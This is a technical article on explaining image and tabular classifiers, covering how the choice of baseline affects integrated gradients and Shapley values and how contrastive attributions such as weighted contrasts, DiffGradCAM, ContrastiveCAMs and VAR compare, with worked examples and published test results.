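Softmax probabilities cannot all be zero. A uniform prediction brings them as close to it as possible, at 0.001 each for a thousand classes but 0.5 each for two. Someone might try to get around this by choosing, for each class, a baseline where that class has a low probability. If b₁, …, bₘ are these baselines, completeness in each column makes the grand total of all the attributions

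Σ pₖ(x) − Σ pₖ(bₖ) = 1 − Σ pₖ(bₖ)

If all classes share a baseline, their baseline probabilities sum to 1, and the attributions summed over all features and classes total 0. With separate baselines, the baseline probabilities can sum to anything from 0 to m, the number of classes. In the three-class example, suppose the baseline is feature C alone for class 1 and feature A alone for classes 2 and 3. The baseline probabilities are then 0.090, 0.245 and 0.090, which sum to 0.425, so the attributions total 0.575.

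| Feature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.155 | 0 | 0 | +0.155 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | +0.420 | 0 | +0.420 |

Each column is correct for its own baseline, but the table gives the impression that no feature lowers the probability of any class.

With class-centred logits, one baseline can satisfy the 2017 advice for every class at once. If the prediction at the baseline is uniform, all the logits are equal, so subtracting their average leaves zero for each class. The centred attributions for each class then add up to the input's centred logit for that class. In the example, these logits are 0, 1 and −1.

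### Undecided, typical or a rival class

The next table shows how the shared baseline affects the attributions for the probability of class 2, which is 0.665 at the input. For the typical baseline, we assume that 80% of inputs contain only C and 20% contain only A. The rival-class baseline is the input without C, which the model assigns to class 1. B's attribution is zero in every row.

| Question | Base output (classes 1, 2, 3) | A | C |
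|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the model not undecided? | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −0.044 | +0.376 |
| Why is the prediction not typical? | 0.205, 0.581, 0.214 | 0 | +0.084 |
| Why class 2 and not class 1? | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0 | +0.420 |

Feature C gets little credit relative to typical inputs, because most of them also contain it, but it gets all the credit relative to the rival class, because it is the only feature that differs.

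A change of baseline can also reverse an attribution's sign. Suppose a model predicts a disease that 10% of patients have, and its log-odds are the sum of a blood-test score and an age score. A typical patient has scores of −1.5 and −0.7, which give a probability of 0.10. A patient with two scores of 0 would have a probability of 0.50. The patient to explain has scores of −0.5 and −0.35, and a probability of 0.30. The Shapley values for the probability of disease are:

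| Feature | Relative to an undecided prediction (0.50) | Relative to a typical patient (0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Age | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.20 | +0.20 |

Both columns are correct because the blood test puts the probability of disease below 50% but above that of most patients. A doctor who wants to know why this patient's risk is raised needs the second column, and could miss a warning sign by reading the first instead.

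A classifier's average prediction on its training data is usually close to the class frequencies. If the last layer has a constant term for each class, the gradient of the loss with respect to the constant for class k is the average of pₖ − yₖ over the training examples. This gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss, so the average of pₖ equals the share of examples in class k. The background inputs should still come from the population the user has in mind. A background sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people would raise the base output to about 0.5 and could bring back the minus signs.

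Using the average input as the baseline is different from averaging the model's predictions over inputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that the mean of the data can be highly atypical, and the model's prediction for it may differ greatly from the average prediction.

### Averaging before or after softmax

Even with fixed background inputs, the base output depends on whether a program averages the probabilities or the logits. For example, if two background inputs have probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the average probabilities are (0.7, 0.3). The logit differences between the two classes are log 9 ≈ 2.197 and log 1 = 0. Their average is log 3 ≈ 1.099, which softmax turns into (0.75, 0.25).

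Averaging logits amounts to taking the geometric mean of each class's probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one. Here the geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224. They add up to 0.894, so averaging log-probabilities and exponentiating does not give a probability vector without rescaling.

Now suppose the model gives an input a probability of 0.72 for class 1. The probability attributions add up to 0.72 − 0.70 = +0.02, but the log-odds attributions add up to 0.944 − 1.099 ≈ −0.154. With the same background, the prediction is therefore above average in probability but below average in log-odds.

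Averaging logits also gives great weight to near-certain predictions. If nine background inputs have a probability of 0.5 and a tenth has 0.999999, the average probability is 0.55, but the average log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.80. By default, SHAP averages the log-odds for boosted trees, but Kernel SHAP with the logit link averages the probabilities and then converts the result to log-odds. A base output converted from log-odds to a probability may therefore not equal the average prediction.

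Some methods also weight the background inputs. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) gives a baseline more weight if masking only a few of the features ranked highest with that baseline cuts the model's output to a set percentage. These weights depend on the output being explained, so computing them separately for each class would produce different base outputs and break the zero-sum property. Using one set of weights for every class would preserve it.

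### Blank images with confident predictions

Classifiers often favour a particular class even when given a blank image, so a black image may not produce an undecided prediction. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) replaced whole images with common baselines, including single colours and noise, and the model confidently predicted a class for most of them.

Checking that one class scores near zero at the baseline would easily miss this problem. If a network gives a black image a probability of 0.9 for one class, the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.1 and all score near zero. But if the network then correctly assigns a picture to the first class with a probability of 0.95, the attributions for that class add up to only 0.05. Users should therefore check the baseline's probabilities for all classes.

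Another weakness of a black baseline is that integrated gradients give black pixels zero attribution, because they do not differ from it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show that the black parts of a killer whale therefore look unimportant. In a medical model with a baseline of zero, a fatal blood sugar level of zero would get no attribution for the predicted danger. Any single colour or value causes the same problem for inputs that match it. Averaging over baselines drawn from the training examples largely avoids this, but takes more computation to converge.

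*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, on 500 ImageNet images, integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image (higher is better). The baseline matters, but such tests cannot easily determine which one is best, because they usually have to fill in the pixels they remove, which can affect the result. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the ranking changed with the filling. They prove that this happens even for linear models, where filling with zeros favours integrated gradients and adding random noise favours the plain gradient. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the blurred baseline did especially well when the test blurred pixels.

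Picard and colleagues also found that fillings which removed more information produced images less like the training data. They address this trade-off by generating an image that sets the network's last internal features to zero. Each logit then equals its constant term, so the image provides no evidence for any class, and the prediction is uniform if the constants are equal.

### Searching for a neutral input

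Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, searches for an undecided prediction directly. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy of the softmax output is highest when all classes are equally likely. Tan starts from some input and changes it step by step in the direction that raises the entropy. The result does not depend on the input being explained, so one search per model is enough. The argument for this method is that a baseline should be uninformative to the model, whatever it looks like to people. For example, a black image gives strong evidence to a classifier that separates black images from white ones, even though it may look empty to a person.

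Tan tested the idea on small artificial datasets where only certain features determined the label, so the correct attributions were known. The baselines with the highest entropy gave attributions close to the correct ones. Tan then compared baselines on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for CIFAR-10:

| Baseline | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
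| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, any image | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

The test replaces important pixels with those of the maximum-entropy baseline and measures how much the entropy rises. Higher scores are better. This should favour the maximum-entropy baseline, but its advantage was small on the convolutional network, and noise did slightly better on CIFAR-10.

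Many inputs can produce a neutral prediction, so requiring one does not determine the baseline. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, narrow the choice for two-class models by treating the features alike. In a one-layer model, they set each feature to its p-th percentile in the data if increasing it raises the output, and to its (100 − p)-th percentile if increasing it lowers the output. They then increase p from 0 until the output reaches the neutral value. Such a p exists because the output changes continuously from its lowest value to its highest.

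Their neutral value is the threshold at which the user's decision changes, which need not be 0.5. If a bank rejects loans with a default risk above 20%, the base output should be 0.2, and the attributions explain why an applicant's risk is above or below that threshold.

Izzo and colleagues tested the method with a threshold of 0.5 on 100 synthetic datasets and on records of 29,351 credit-card clients. As they replaced features with baseline values, only the neutral baseline brought the model's log-odds steadily to zero on all the data. The log-odds end at zero by design, because the neutral baseline itself has log-odds of zero. In a more independent test, they replaced the most important features with their averages and retrained the model. The neutral baseline did best on the credit-card data, but averaging over background inputs did best on the synthetic data. For deeper networks, the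 method works backwards through the layers, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, instead recommend the nearest realistic point on the decision boundary, where two classes are equally likely. Their search moves towards random training examples of whichever class is currently less likely, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches 0.5. A nearby baseline keeps the path from crossing other parts of the boundary and picking up unrelated gradients. In their tests on synthetic data, including simulated brain images, these baselines gave only positive attributions, which they consider an advantage.

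But a linear model shows why all-positive attributions can be a drawback. If feature i has weight wᵢ and the input's log-odds are s, the nearest boundary point gives the feature a log-odds attribution of

s × wᵢ² / Σ wⱼ²

With weights of 3 and 1, the first feature gets 90% of the log-odds for every input. The attributions reflect the classifier's weights more than the individual input, so they cannot show that one feature counted against the prediction or that two inputs received the same score for different reasons.

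### Choosing the prediction first

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) extends the search to many classes. It uses a uniform prediction as the target and changes the input step by step until the model's prediction approaches it. It then computes attributions from the gradients of the predicted class's logit along this path. The target could also be a rival class or a tie between two classes, but the experiments use only the uniform prediction.

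Lowering the model's certainty alone can bring back the microscope problem. In one example, the prediction became much more uniform while the image looked almost the same. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore add penalties that favour smooth images and smooth changes. They compared their method with ten others on six ImageNet networks. It scored highest on five of the networks on a measure of how well the sizes of the attributions match changes in confidence as pixels are restored. A method that follows a path of blurred images ranked pixels better, perhaps because the tests also used blurring.

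The search often stops short of a uniform prediction. The remaining gap, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 for a uniform prediction and 6.9 for certainty about one class. With no limit on step length, the average gap ranged from 0.15 to 2.4 across five networks, and the method's usual limit tended to widen it. Completeness still holds approximately, but relative to the point the search reached. The method took 44 to 319 seconds per image, 5 to 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps.

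### Generated examples of a rival class

A good baseline for explaining why a model labels a picture "apple" and not "orange" would be the same picture with an orange in place of the apple. Pixels the two pictures share would then get little or no credit, which suits this question. A black baseline works poorly even if one attributes the difference between the two classes' scores. The score for "orange" is likely to stay near zero along the path from the black image to the apple, so subtracting it barely changes the attributions.

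Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, generate such pictures with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network creates images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. For an input x and a rival class r, the ideal baseline x′ minimises

distance(x, x′) − log R(x′) − log pᵣ(x′)

where R(x′) is the probability that the image is realistic and pᵣ(x′) is the classifier's probability for the rival class. The three terms make the baseline close to the input, realistic and typical of the rival class. GANMEX trains its image generator on a loss with corresponding terms, using the classifier to be explained to judge the class.

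One test used pictures of a pizza or a stop sign pasted onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest, with each combination as a separate class. If two classes differ only in the object, the attributions should fall on the object, and if they differ only in the scene, on the background. The measure divides the average absolute attribution in the shared area by that in the area that differs, so lower is better. These are the results for integrated gradients:

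| Baseline | Different object | Different scene |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the rival class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the rival class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX did best in both cases. But when only the scene differed, its attributions were still slightly stronger on the shared object than on the background.

Shih and colleagues also used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and street-view house numbers (SVHN). They changed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how quickly the score difference fell, where higher values are better. For integrated gradients on MNIST, the value was 1.42 with GANMEX, 1.26 with random rival images and 0.61 with a zero baseline. On CIFAR-10, the values were 0.49, 0.52 and 0.30. On all three datasets, random rival images also did better than GANMEX on two measures of the effect of changing single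 pixels. Much of the improvement over a zero baseline therefore seems to come from using the rival class at all, and a generator is not always worth the extra work.

The explanation may depend more on the generator than on the classifier. Shih and colleagues tested this by replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The baselines and heatmaps changed with GANMEX, as they should, but not with a GAN trained separately from the classifier. Using the classifier as the judge is therefore essential, but the generator can still influence the result. On coloured digits, for example, a version without the term that keeps the baseline close to the input could change a digit's colour as well as its shape, although colour had nothing to do with the class.

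Another objection is that integrated gradients still use unrealistic inputs, because a blend of two real pictures is usually not realistic. A closer baseline shortens the path but does not solve this. On SVHN, the average distance from the baseline to the input was 3.4 for GANMEX, 5.9 for the nearest training image and 26.5 for a zero baseline.

Training the generator took 5 to 24 hours on one graphics processor for the three small-image datasets, after which each baseline took less than a tenth of a second. Shih and colleagues expect more difficulty with many classes or few images per class. A simpler alternative in those cases is a sample of real images from the rival class, as long as the user first checks that the classifier assigns them to that class.

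## How can an attribution explain one class against the others?

To explain why a model chose one class over the others, a user can subtract the other classes' logit attributions from those of the chosen class. This removes any amount that all the logits share. The result depends on which rivals are included, because a feature can favour the chosen class over one rival but count against it relative to another. If the rivals are weighted by their probabilities, a gradient heatmap looks the same as the heatmap for the chosen class's probability. In tests, these contrastive attributions help most when the model finds several classes plausible, although some of the tests favour them by design.

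### Four ways to choose the rivals

Write φᵢ(oⱼ) for feature i's attribution for the logit of class j. A contrastive attribution for class c is

φᵢ(o꜀) − Σ wⱼ φᵢ(oⱼ), summed over all classes except c

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1. There are four common choices of weights:

- One rival: a class chosen by the user has weight 1, and the others have weight 0.
- The average rival: each of the m − 1 other classes has weight 1/(m − 1).
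- The strongest rival: the other class with the highest logit has weight 1.
- All rivals by softmax share: wⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − p꜀), which is the probability of class j if class c is ruled out.

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes a contrast by φᵢ(g) − Σ wⱼ φᵢ(g). This is zero because the weights add up to 1, so all four contrasts are shift-invariant.

In the three-class example, the full input has probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. Among the rivals of class 2, class 1 therefore has a share of 0.245 / 0.335 = 0.73 and class 3 a share of 0.27. The contrasts for class 2 are:

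| Class 2 against | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (also the strongest rival) | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Class 3 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| The average rival | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Both rivals by softmax share | −0.46 | 0 | +1.73 | +1.27 |

B gets zero in every row. A raises the logits of classes 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 0, so it counts against class 2 relative to class 1 but for class 2 relative to class 3. Whether A is evidence for class 2 therefore depends on the alternative. The weighted contrast for class 2 is 1 − 0.73 × 2 − 0.27 × 0 = −0.46, which is negative because class 1 has most of the weight.

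The contrast with one rival, o꜀ − oᵣ, is the logarithm of p꜀ / pᵣ, so exponentiating the attributions gives the factors that multiply this ratio. C multiplies the ratio of class 2 to class 1 by 7.39 and A multiplies it by 0.37, so together they raise it from 1 to 2.72. This contrast is useful to a doctor who has to decide between two diagnoses, or to a developer who wants to know why a model preferred a wrong class to the correct one. A user can combine it with a baseline from the rival class, and researchers also use it to compare two candidate words in a language model.

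The contrast between a class and the average of the other classes equals the class-centred attribution multiplied by m / (m − 1), where m is the number of classes, so the two always have the same signs and rankings. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) uses the class-centred version at each location of an image network's last feature map and keeps only positive results, to suppress locations that support many classes equally.

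A user who compares a class with its strongest rival has to decide whether to fix the rival in advance. If the rival is always class 1, feature A's Shapley value is −1. If the program picks the strongest rival again for each set of features, A's value is −0.5, because class 3 is the stronger rival when only C is present.

### The weighted contrast and the gradient of the probability

For gradients, the weighted contrast follows from the earlier formula for the gradient of a probability:

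∂p꜀/∂x = p꜀ × [∂o꜀/∂x − Σ pⱼ ∂oⱼ/∂x]

The sum includes class c itself. Taking that term out of the sum leaves (1 − p꜀) × ∂o꜀/∂x minus the terms for the rivals. Dividing the bracket by 1 − p꜀ turns each rival's pⱼ into its softmax share wⱼ, so

∂p꜀/∂x = p꜀ (1 − p꜀) × [∂o꜀/∂x − Σ wⱼ ∂oⱼ/∂x], summed over all classes except c

The expression in the new bracket is the weighted contrast, which equals the gradient of the one-vs-rest log-odds. Rescaling the heatmap cancels the factor in front of the bracket.

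Cai proves the corresponding result for Grad-CAM. If Eₖ is the heatmap for the logit of class k, the heatmap for the probability of class c is

p꜀ × Σ pₖ (E꜀ − Eₖ), summed over all classes except c

The heatmap for the softmax probability p꜀ is p꜀ times a sum of one-rival contrasts, each weighted by the rival's probability. The rivals' probabilities sum to 1 − p꜀, so the heatmap equals p꜀ (1 − p꜀) times the weighted contrast. The proof works for any method that is linear in the gradients, including HiResCAM. For Grad-CAM, it applies to the heatmaps before the last step, which sets negative values to zero. Subtracting heatmaps after this step gives a different result.

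One backward pass from the probability gives the weighted contrast without computing a heatmap for every class. Starting the pass from the log-odds instead avoids the rounding problem near certainty.

The equality holds only at a single point. At the full input, increasing A slightly would lower the log-odds of class 2 at a rate of 0.46. But adding A to an input that already contains C leaves the probability of class 2 unchanged. As A increases from 0 to 1, the slope goes from +0.46, when class 3 is more probable than class 1, to −0.46, when class 1 is more probable, and the increase and decrease cancel. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value of the log-odds also take account of points before the full input, and give A −0.24 and −0.22 respectively. They are contrasts too, but their weights change as features are added.

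### Tests on similar bird species

Wang and Wang proposed the weighted contrast in 2022. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments with their own code. In one experiment, they used nine networks and changed the pixels of ImageNet pictures very slightly in the direction given by each gradient. Using the gradient of the logit, or of the logit's contrast with the average rival, raised the class's logit. Using the gradient of the weighted contrast, or of the contrast with the strongest rival, raised the class's probability and the networks' accuracy.

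Another experiment used CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and only pictures for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two species, Eriksson and colleagues computed a Grad-CAM heatmap, kept either its positive or its negative parts, and blurred the rest of the picture. They then measured the species' relative probability, which is its share of the total for the top two:

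| Parts kept | Species | Whole picture | Heatmap for the logit | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Positive | Second | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative | Most likely | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Negative | Second | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

When only the positive parts for the second species remained, its relative probability was 0.461 with the logit and 0.759 with the contrast. The logit heatmap did not separate the evidence for the second species from the evidence for the first. In the last row, keeping the parts it marked as evidence against the second species raised that species' relative probability from 0.288 to 0.402, when it should have fallen. Replacing the removed parts with zeros or average colours gave similar results, as did two other attribution methods.

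Eriksson and colleagues object that these results are almost guaranteed, because both experiments score the explanations by probability and the weighted contrast is the gradient of a probability. The objection is even stronger for the bird experiment, where the relative probability of two species depends only on the difference between their logits. When those two species have most of the probability, the contrast attributes something close to that difference. The experiment is still not entirely circular, since a gradient describes small changes and blurring removes large parts of the picture. It shows that the contrast can identify what separates two species, but it doesn't show that the logit heatmap is a worse explanation of the logit.

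They also point out that computing gradients from the probability was already common before 2022. On their first readings of Wang and Wang's paper, they missed that its new method amounts to doing this.

The advantage shrinks when the model is confident. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on pictures where the second species had a probability below 0.1 and the first averaged 0.985. Keeping the positive parts gave a relative probability of 0.981 with the logit and 0.979 with the contrast. The contrast was still better at finding negative parts, which reduced the relative probability to 0.351, against 0.442 for the logit. They suggest two reasons. When no other class is likely, the heatmaps of the many unlikely classes largely cancel one another. Gradients for a class also tend to grow with its logit, so the predicted class's own heatmap dominates the subtraction. A contrast with one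 chosen rival remains useful in such cases, especially when the confident prediction is wrong.

### Averaging over a thousand rivals

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, compare three contrasts by applying Grad-CAM to the class's logit minus the mean, the maximum or the log-sum-exp of the other logits. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum:

log [ Σ exp(oⱼ) / (m − 1) ], summed over all classes except c

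Subtracting it from o꜀ gives the one-vs-rest log-odds plus a constant, so this version is the weighted contrast.

Piland and colleagues computed heatmaps for 5,000 ImageNet pictures with four networks and rescaled them to values from 0 to 1. The average squared difference from ordinary Grad-CAM was below 0.001 on all four networks for the mean, 0.03 to 0.09 for the maximum, and 0.006 to 0.085 for the log-sum-exp. They recommend the mean for ImageNet because an average of many logits varies little and because the mean can replace Grad-CAM without changing the heatmaps of normal networks.

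The same result is also a reason not to use the mean to explain a close decision. As in the earlier husky and malamute example, the one serious competitor has a weight of only about 0.001 in the mean, so subtracting the mean removes little of its evidence. Eriksson and colleagues likewise found that contrasts with the average rival looked almost identical to logit heatmaps.

The near-perfect match also suggests that ordinary training gave the logits of these four networks only a small shared part, or at least one with much the same shape as the heatmaps. Otherwise, subtracting the average heatmap would usually have changed the heatmaps.

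To test resistance to manipulation, Piland and colleagues fine-tuned each network to move its heatmaps to the edges of the picture while still classifying correctly. They then measured how much each type of heatmap changed. Lower values are better:

| Network | Grad-CAM | Mean | Maximum | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.102 | 0.046 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| ResNet | 0.232 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
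| Inception | 0.255 | 0.040 | 0.124 | 0.113 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.086 | 0.081 |

The mean changed least on three networks but slightly more than Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, where the log-sum-exp changed least. Because contrasts are shift-invariant, a change common to all the logits would not affect them. They changed anyway, so the fine-tuning must also have altered the differences between classes. An attack aimed directly at the contrast might do more damage than this one, which targeted ordinary heatmaps.

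### Contrasts that determine the prediction

The ContrastiveCAMs of Setpal and Liu subtract another class's HiResCAM heatmap, or the average over all classes, from that of the chosen class. The entries of a contrast with one rival add up to a difference between logits, just as those of a HiResCAM heatmap add up to a logit. If D꜀ᵣ is this sum for classes c and r, then

p꜀ = 1 / Σ exp(−D꜀ᵣ), summed over all classes r, with D꜀꜀ = 0

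The one-rival contrasts for a class therefore determine its probability, which its logit heatmap alone does not. In the three-class example, the contrasts for class 2 total 1 against class 1 and 2 against class 3, so its probability is 1 / [exp(−1) + 1 + exp(−2)] = 0.665, which matches the softmax output.

Setpal and Liu also prove that a location has no influence on the probability if all the contrasts are zero there. A location here is a cell of the last feature map, whose features may depend on a much larger part of the picture.

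Setpal and Liu regard this link to the probability as an advantage over DiffGradCAM, because ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps do not generally add up to the logits. The difference disappears in many common networks. Cai notes that if a network averages each feature map just before its last layer, every location in a map has the same gradient. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then give the same heatmap for that layer.

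Setpal and Liu also use their contrasts in training. Their loss function penalises the absolute value of the contrasts in the background, so the network cannot reduce the penalty by shifting all its heatmaps together. With finer heatmaps, this cut the background's share of the average contrast from 28% to 9% on ImageNet pictures with replaced backgrounds. Accuracy on these pictures reached 76.8%, about two percentage points higher than with ordinary training and about one higher than with EBL, the best of the other methods. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.3%. The new loss also differs from EBL in other ways, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from using contrasts.

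### Heatmaps that look alike for every class

Contrasts first became popular because some attribution methods gave nearly the same heatmap for every class. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found this problem in layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class's logit backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it. The heatmaps for the top three classes were almost identical, even to the heatmap for ten randomly chosen classes together. Gu and colleagues attribute this to relevance flowing only through neurons that are active for the image, which are the same for every class.

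Unlike a shared amount in the logits, this problem comes from the attribution method rather than the network, but subtraction helps with both. Gu and colleagues compute a second heatmap for a virtual opposite class, such as "not a zebra", by spreading the zebra's score evenly over all the other classes. They subtract this heatmap from the zebra's and keep only the positive values.

*CASE* (2025) proposes a contrastive extension of Grad-CAM and a test for this problem. The test computes heatmaps for different classes on the same picture and measures how much their highest-ranked pixels overlap. A method fails if the typical overlap exceeds a lenient threshold. The test doesn't require a known correct explanation, but low overlap alone doesn't mean a heatmap is correct.

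Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, replace subtraction with a competition between classes. They give each pixel a score for every class by multiplying the pixel's value by the gradient of that class's logit. They keep a positive score only if no other class has a higher one for that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. They set all other scores to zero.

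Competition between classes was meant to pass the test that replaces a network's weights with random numbers. Many methods fail this test because their heatmaps depend so much on the picture that they still outline the object. With competition, the randomized network's heatmap is almost blank, since each of k classes has only a 1/k chance of winning a given pixel. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that competition selects the right pixels in a trained network, because the random network's heatmap would be almost blank even if it selected the wrong ones.

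### Softmax across heatmaps

A softer version of this competition is VAR ("Visualizing Actually Relevant features"), proposed by Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*. It works in three steps:

1. Compute a heatmap H for each class in a chosen set.
2. At each pixel, apply softmax to the classes' values: M꜀ = exp(H꜀ / 0.1) / Σ exp(Hⱼ / 0.1).
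3. Multiply H꜀ by M꜀, and set the pixel to zero unless M꜀ exceeds an equal share by more than 0.01. With four classes, an equal share is 0.25.

Users can choose the set of classes. The program can also choose it, taking either the most likely classes plus the least likely one, or only the single most likely and the single least likely class.

Applying these steps directly to the example's logit attributions for class 2 removes A and B and leaves C with a value of about 1. But VAR uses the comparison only to select and weight the original values, so it does not fully remove the shared amount. Suppose B added 3.01 to the logit of class 2 and still added 3 to the others. A contrast would give B 0.01, while VAR would give it 1.07, slightly more than C. Gupta and Arora's rule would give it the full 3.01.

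Walter and colleagues tested VAR with the grid pointing game, which combines four ImageNet pictures of different classes into a two-by-two grid. The score is the share of a class's positive attribution that falls in its own quarter. A second test blurs a picture, restores the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks the class's probability. Each cell gives the score without and with VAR, and higher is better:

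| Method | Grid, ResNet-50 | Grid, vision transformer | Restored pixels, ResNet-50 | Restored pixels, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 → 0.89 | 0.27 → 0.54 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.38 → 0.49 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.52 |
| Input × gradient | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.33 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
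| Integrated gradients | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.36 → 0.50 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.55 |

The gains in the grid game are large, but the test suits VAR because VAR's set consisted of exactly the four classes in the grid. On ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset, where objects overlap and backgrounds are complex, the average gain on ResNet-50 was only 0.04. The gains are also relative to unmodified heatmaps, so they do not show whether softmax works better than plain subtraction.

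*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) raises a more basic problem with the grid game. In a grid with two dogs of different breeds, features of the second dog can change the logit of the first dog's breed. A heatmap that highlights both dogs may therefore explain that logit correctly, even though it gets a lower score in the game. A high score indicates a good contrastive explanation, one that shows what distinguishes this class from the other three.

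For example, in a picture with a zebra and a bison, the network assigned "zebra" a probability of 1.00. Removing the pixels that guided backpropagation highlighted for "bison" reduced that probability to 0.00, so the method had highlighted the zebra too. Removing the pixels that VAR highlighted for "bison" reduced it only to 0.97.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (ICML 2026), Walter and colleagues extend this work. They identify the use of logits as a main cause of unspecific heatmaps, and find that comparing the heatmaps of several classes improves 18 attribution methods on 7 architectures by up to a factor of two.

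### Where contrasts made heatmaps worse

In the 2025 tests, VAR lowered the restored-pixel score of three of the five methods on the vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and processes each one using information from all the others. Walter and colleagues suggest that VAR highlights only the parts that distinguish a class, such as the handle of a mug, while the test gives higher scores for highlighting the whole object. This may be part of the reason, but it does not explain why VAR slightly improved the scores of all five methods on ResNet-50 in the same test.

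The architecture probably matters too. In a convolutional network, a location in a late layer corresponds roughly to a location in the picture, whereas a vision transformer mixes information from distant patches from the first layer on. Setpal and Liu consider ContrastiveCAMs unsuitable for vision transformers for this reason. Eriksson and colleagues found that Grad-CAM heatmaps for a vision transformer were mostly meaningless with or without a contrast. They got better results with attention rollout, which tracks how information flows between patches through all the layers. For a picture with similar probabilities for pad thai and rice, adding the contrast made the attention rollout heatmaps more detailed.

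Mixing between patches can't fully explain the losses either. Input × gradient works on the pixels rather than a late layer, but its score on the vision transformer still fell. Some of the largest losses occurred on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, where VAR reduced the score of Guided Grad-CAM from 0.62 to 0.51 and a related score based on accuracy from 0.81 to 0.53. It is therefore safer to test a contrast on your own network before relying on it.

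### Does a contrast hide evidence that classes share?

A contrast between two similar classes gives no credit to what they have in common, even if that explains most of the prediction. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes has equal logits at the baseline. A dog's outline raises the logits of husky and malamute by 10 each, and its blue eyes raise the logit of husky by 1. The model then gives husky a probability of 0.72 and malamute 0.27. The attributions for husky depend on the contrast:

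| Attribution for husky | Outline | Blue eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Against malamute | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted contrast at the input | 0.43 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the log-odds | 6.86 | 1 |
| Against the average rival | 9.99 | 1 |

The first row correctly explains why the model scored husky above malamute, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the outline did not matter. The weighted contrast has almost the same problem, because the outline has already reduced the total probability of the 998 other classes to only 0.01 at the input. The Shapley value of the log-odds also depends on the baseline, where these classes still have substantial probability, so it attributes most of the change in log-odds to the outline. Anyone who wants to include shared evidence can attribute the log-odds relative to an undecided baseline, and add a contrast with the closest competing class to explain the final choice.

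Walter and colleagues argue that VAR preserves evidence common to several classes, while methods that subtract heatmaps lose it. If two similar classes have the same high value at a pixel and a third has a low one, softmax gives the first two about 0.5 each. This exceeds an equal share of 0.33, so the pixel stays in both heatmaps at half its value. In one of their pictures, VAR highlights features that "notebook" and "keyboard" have in common.

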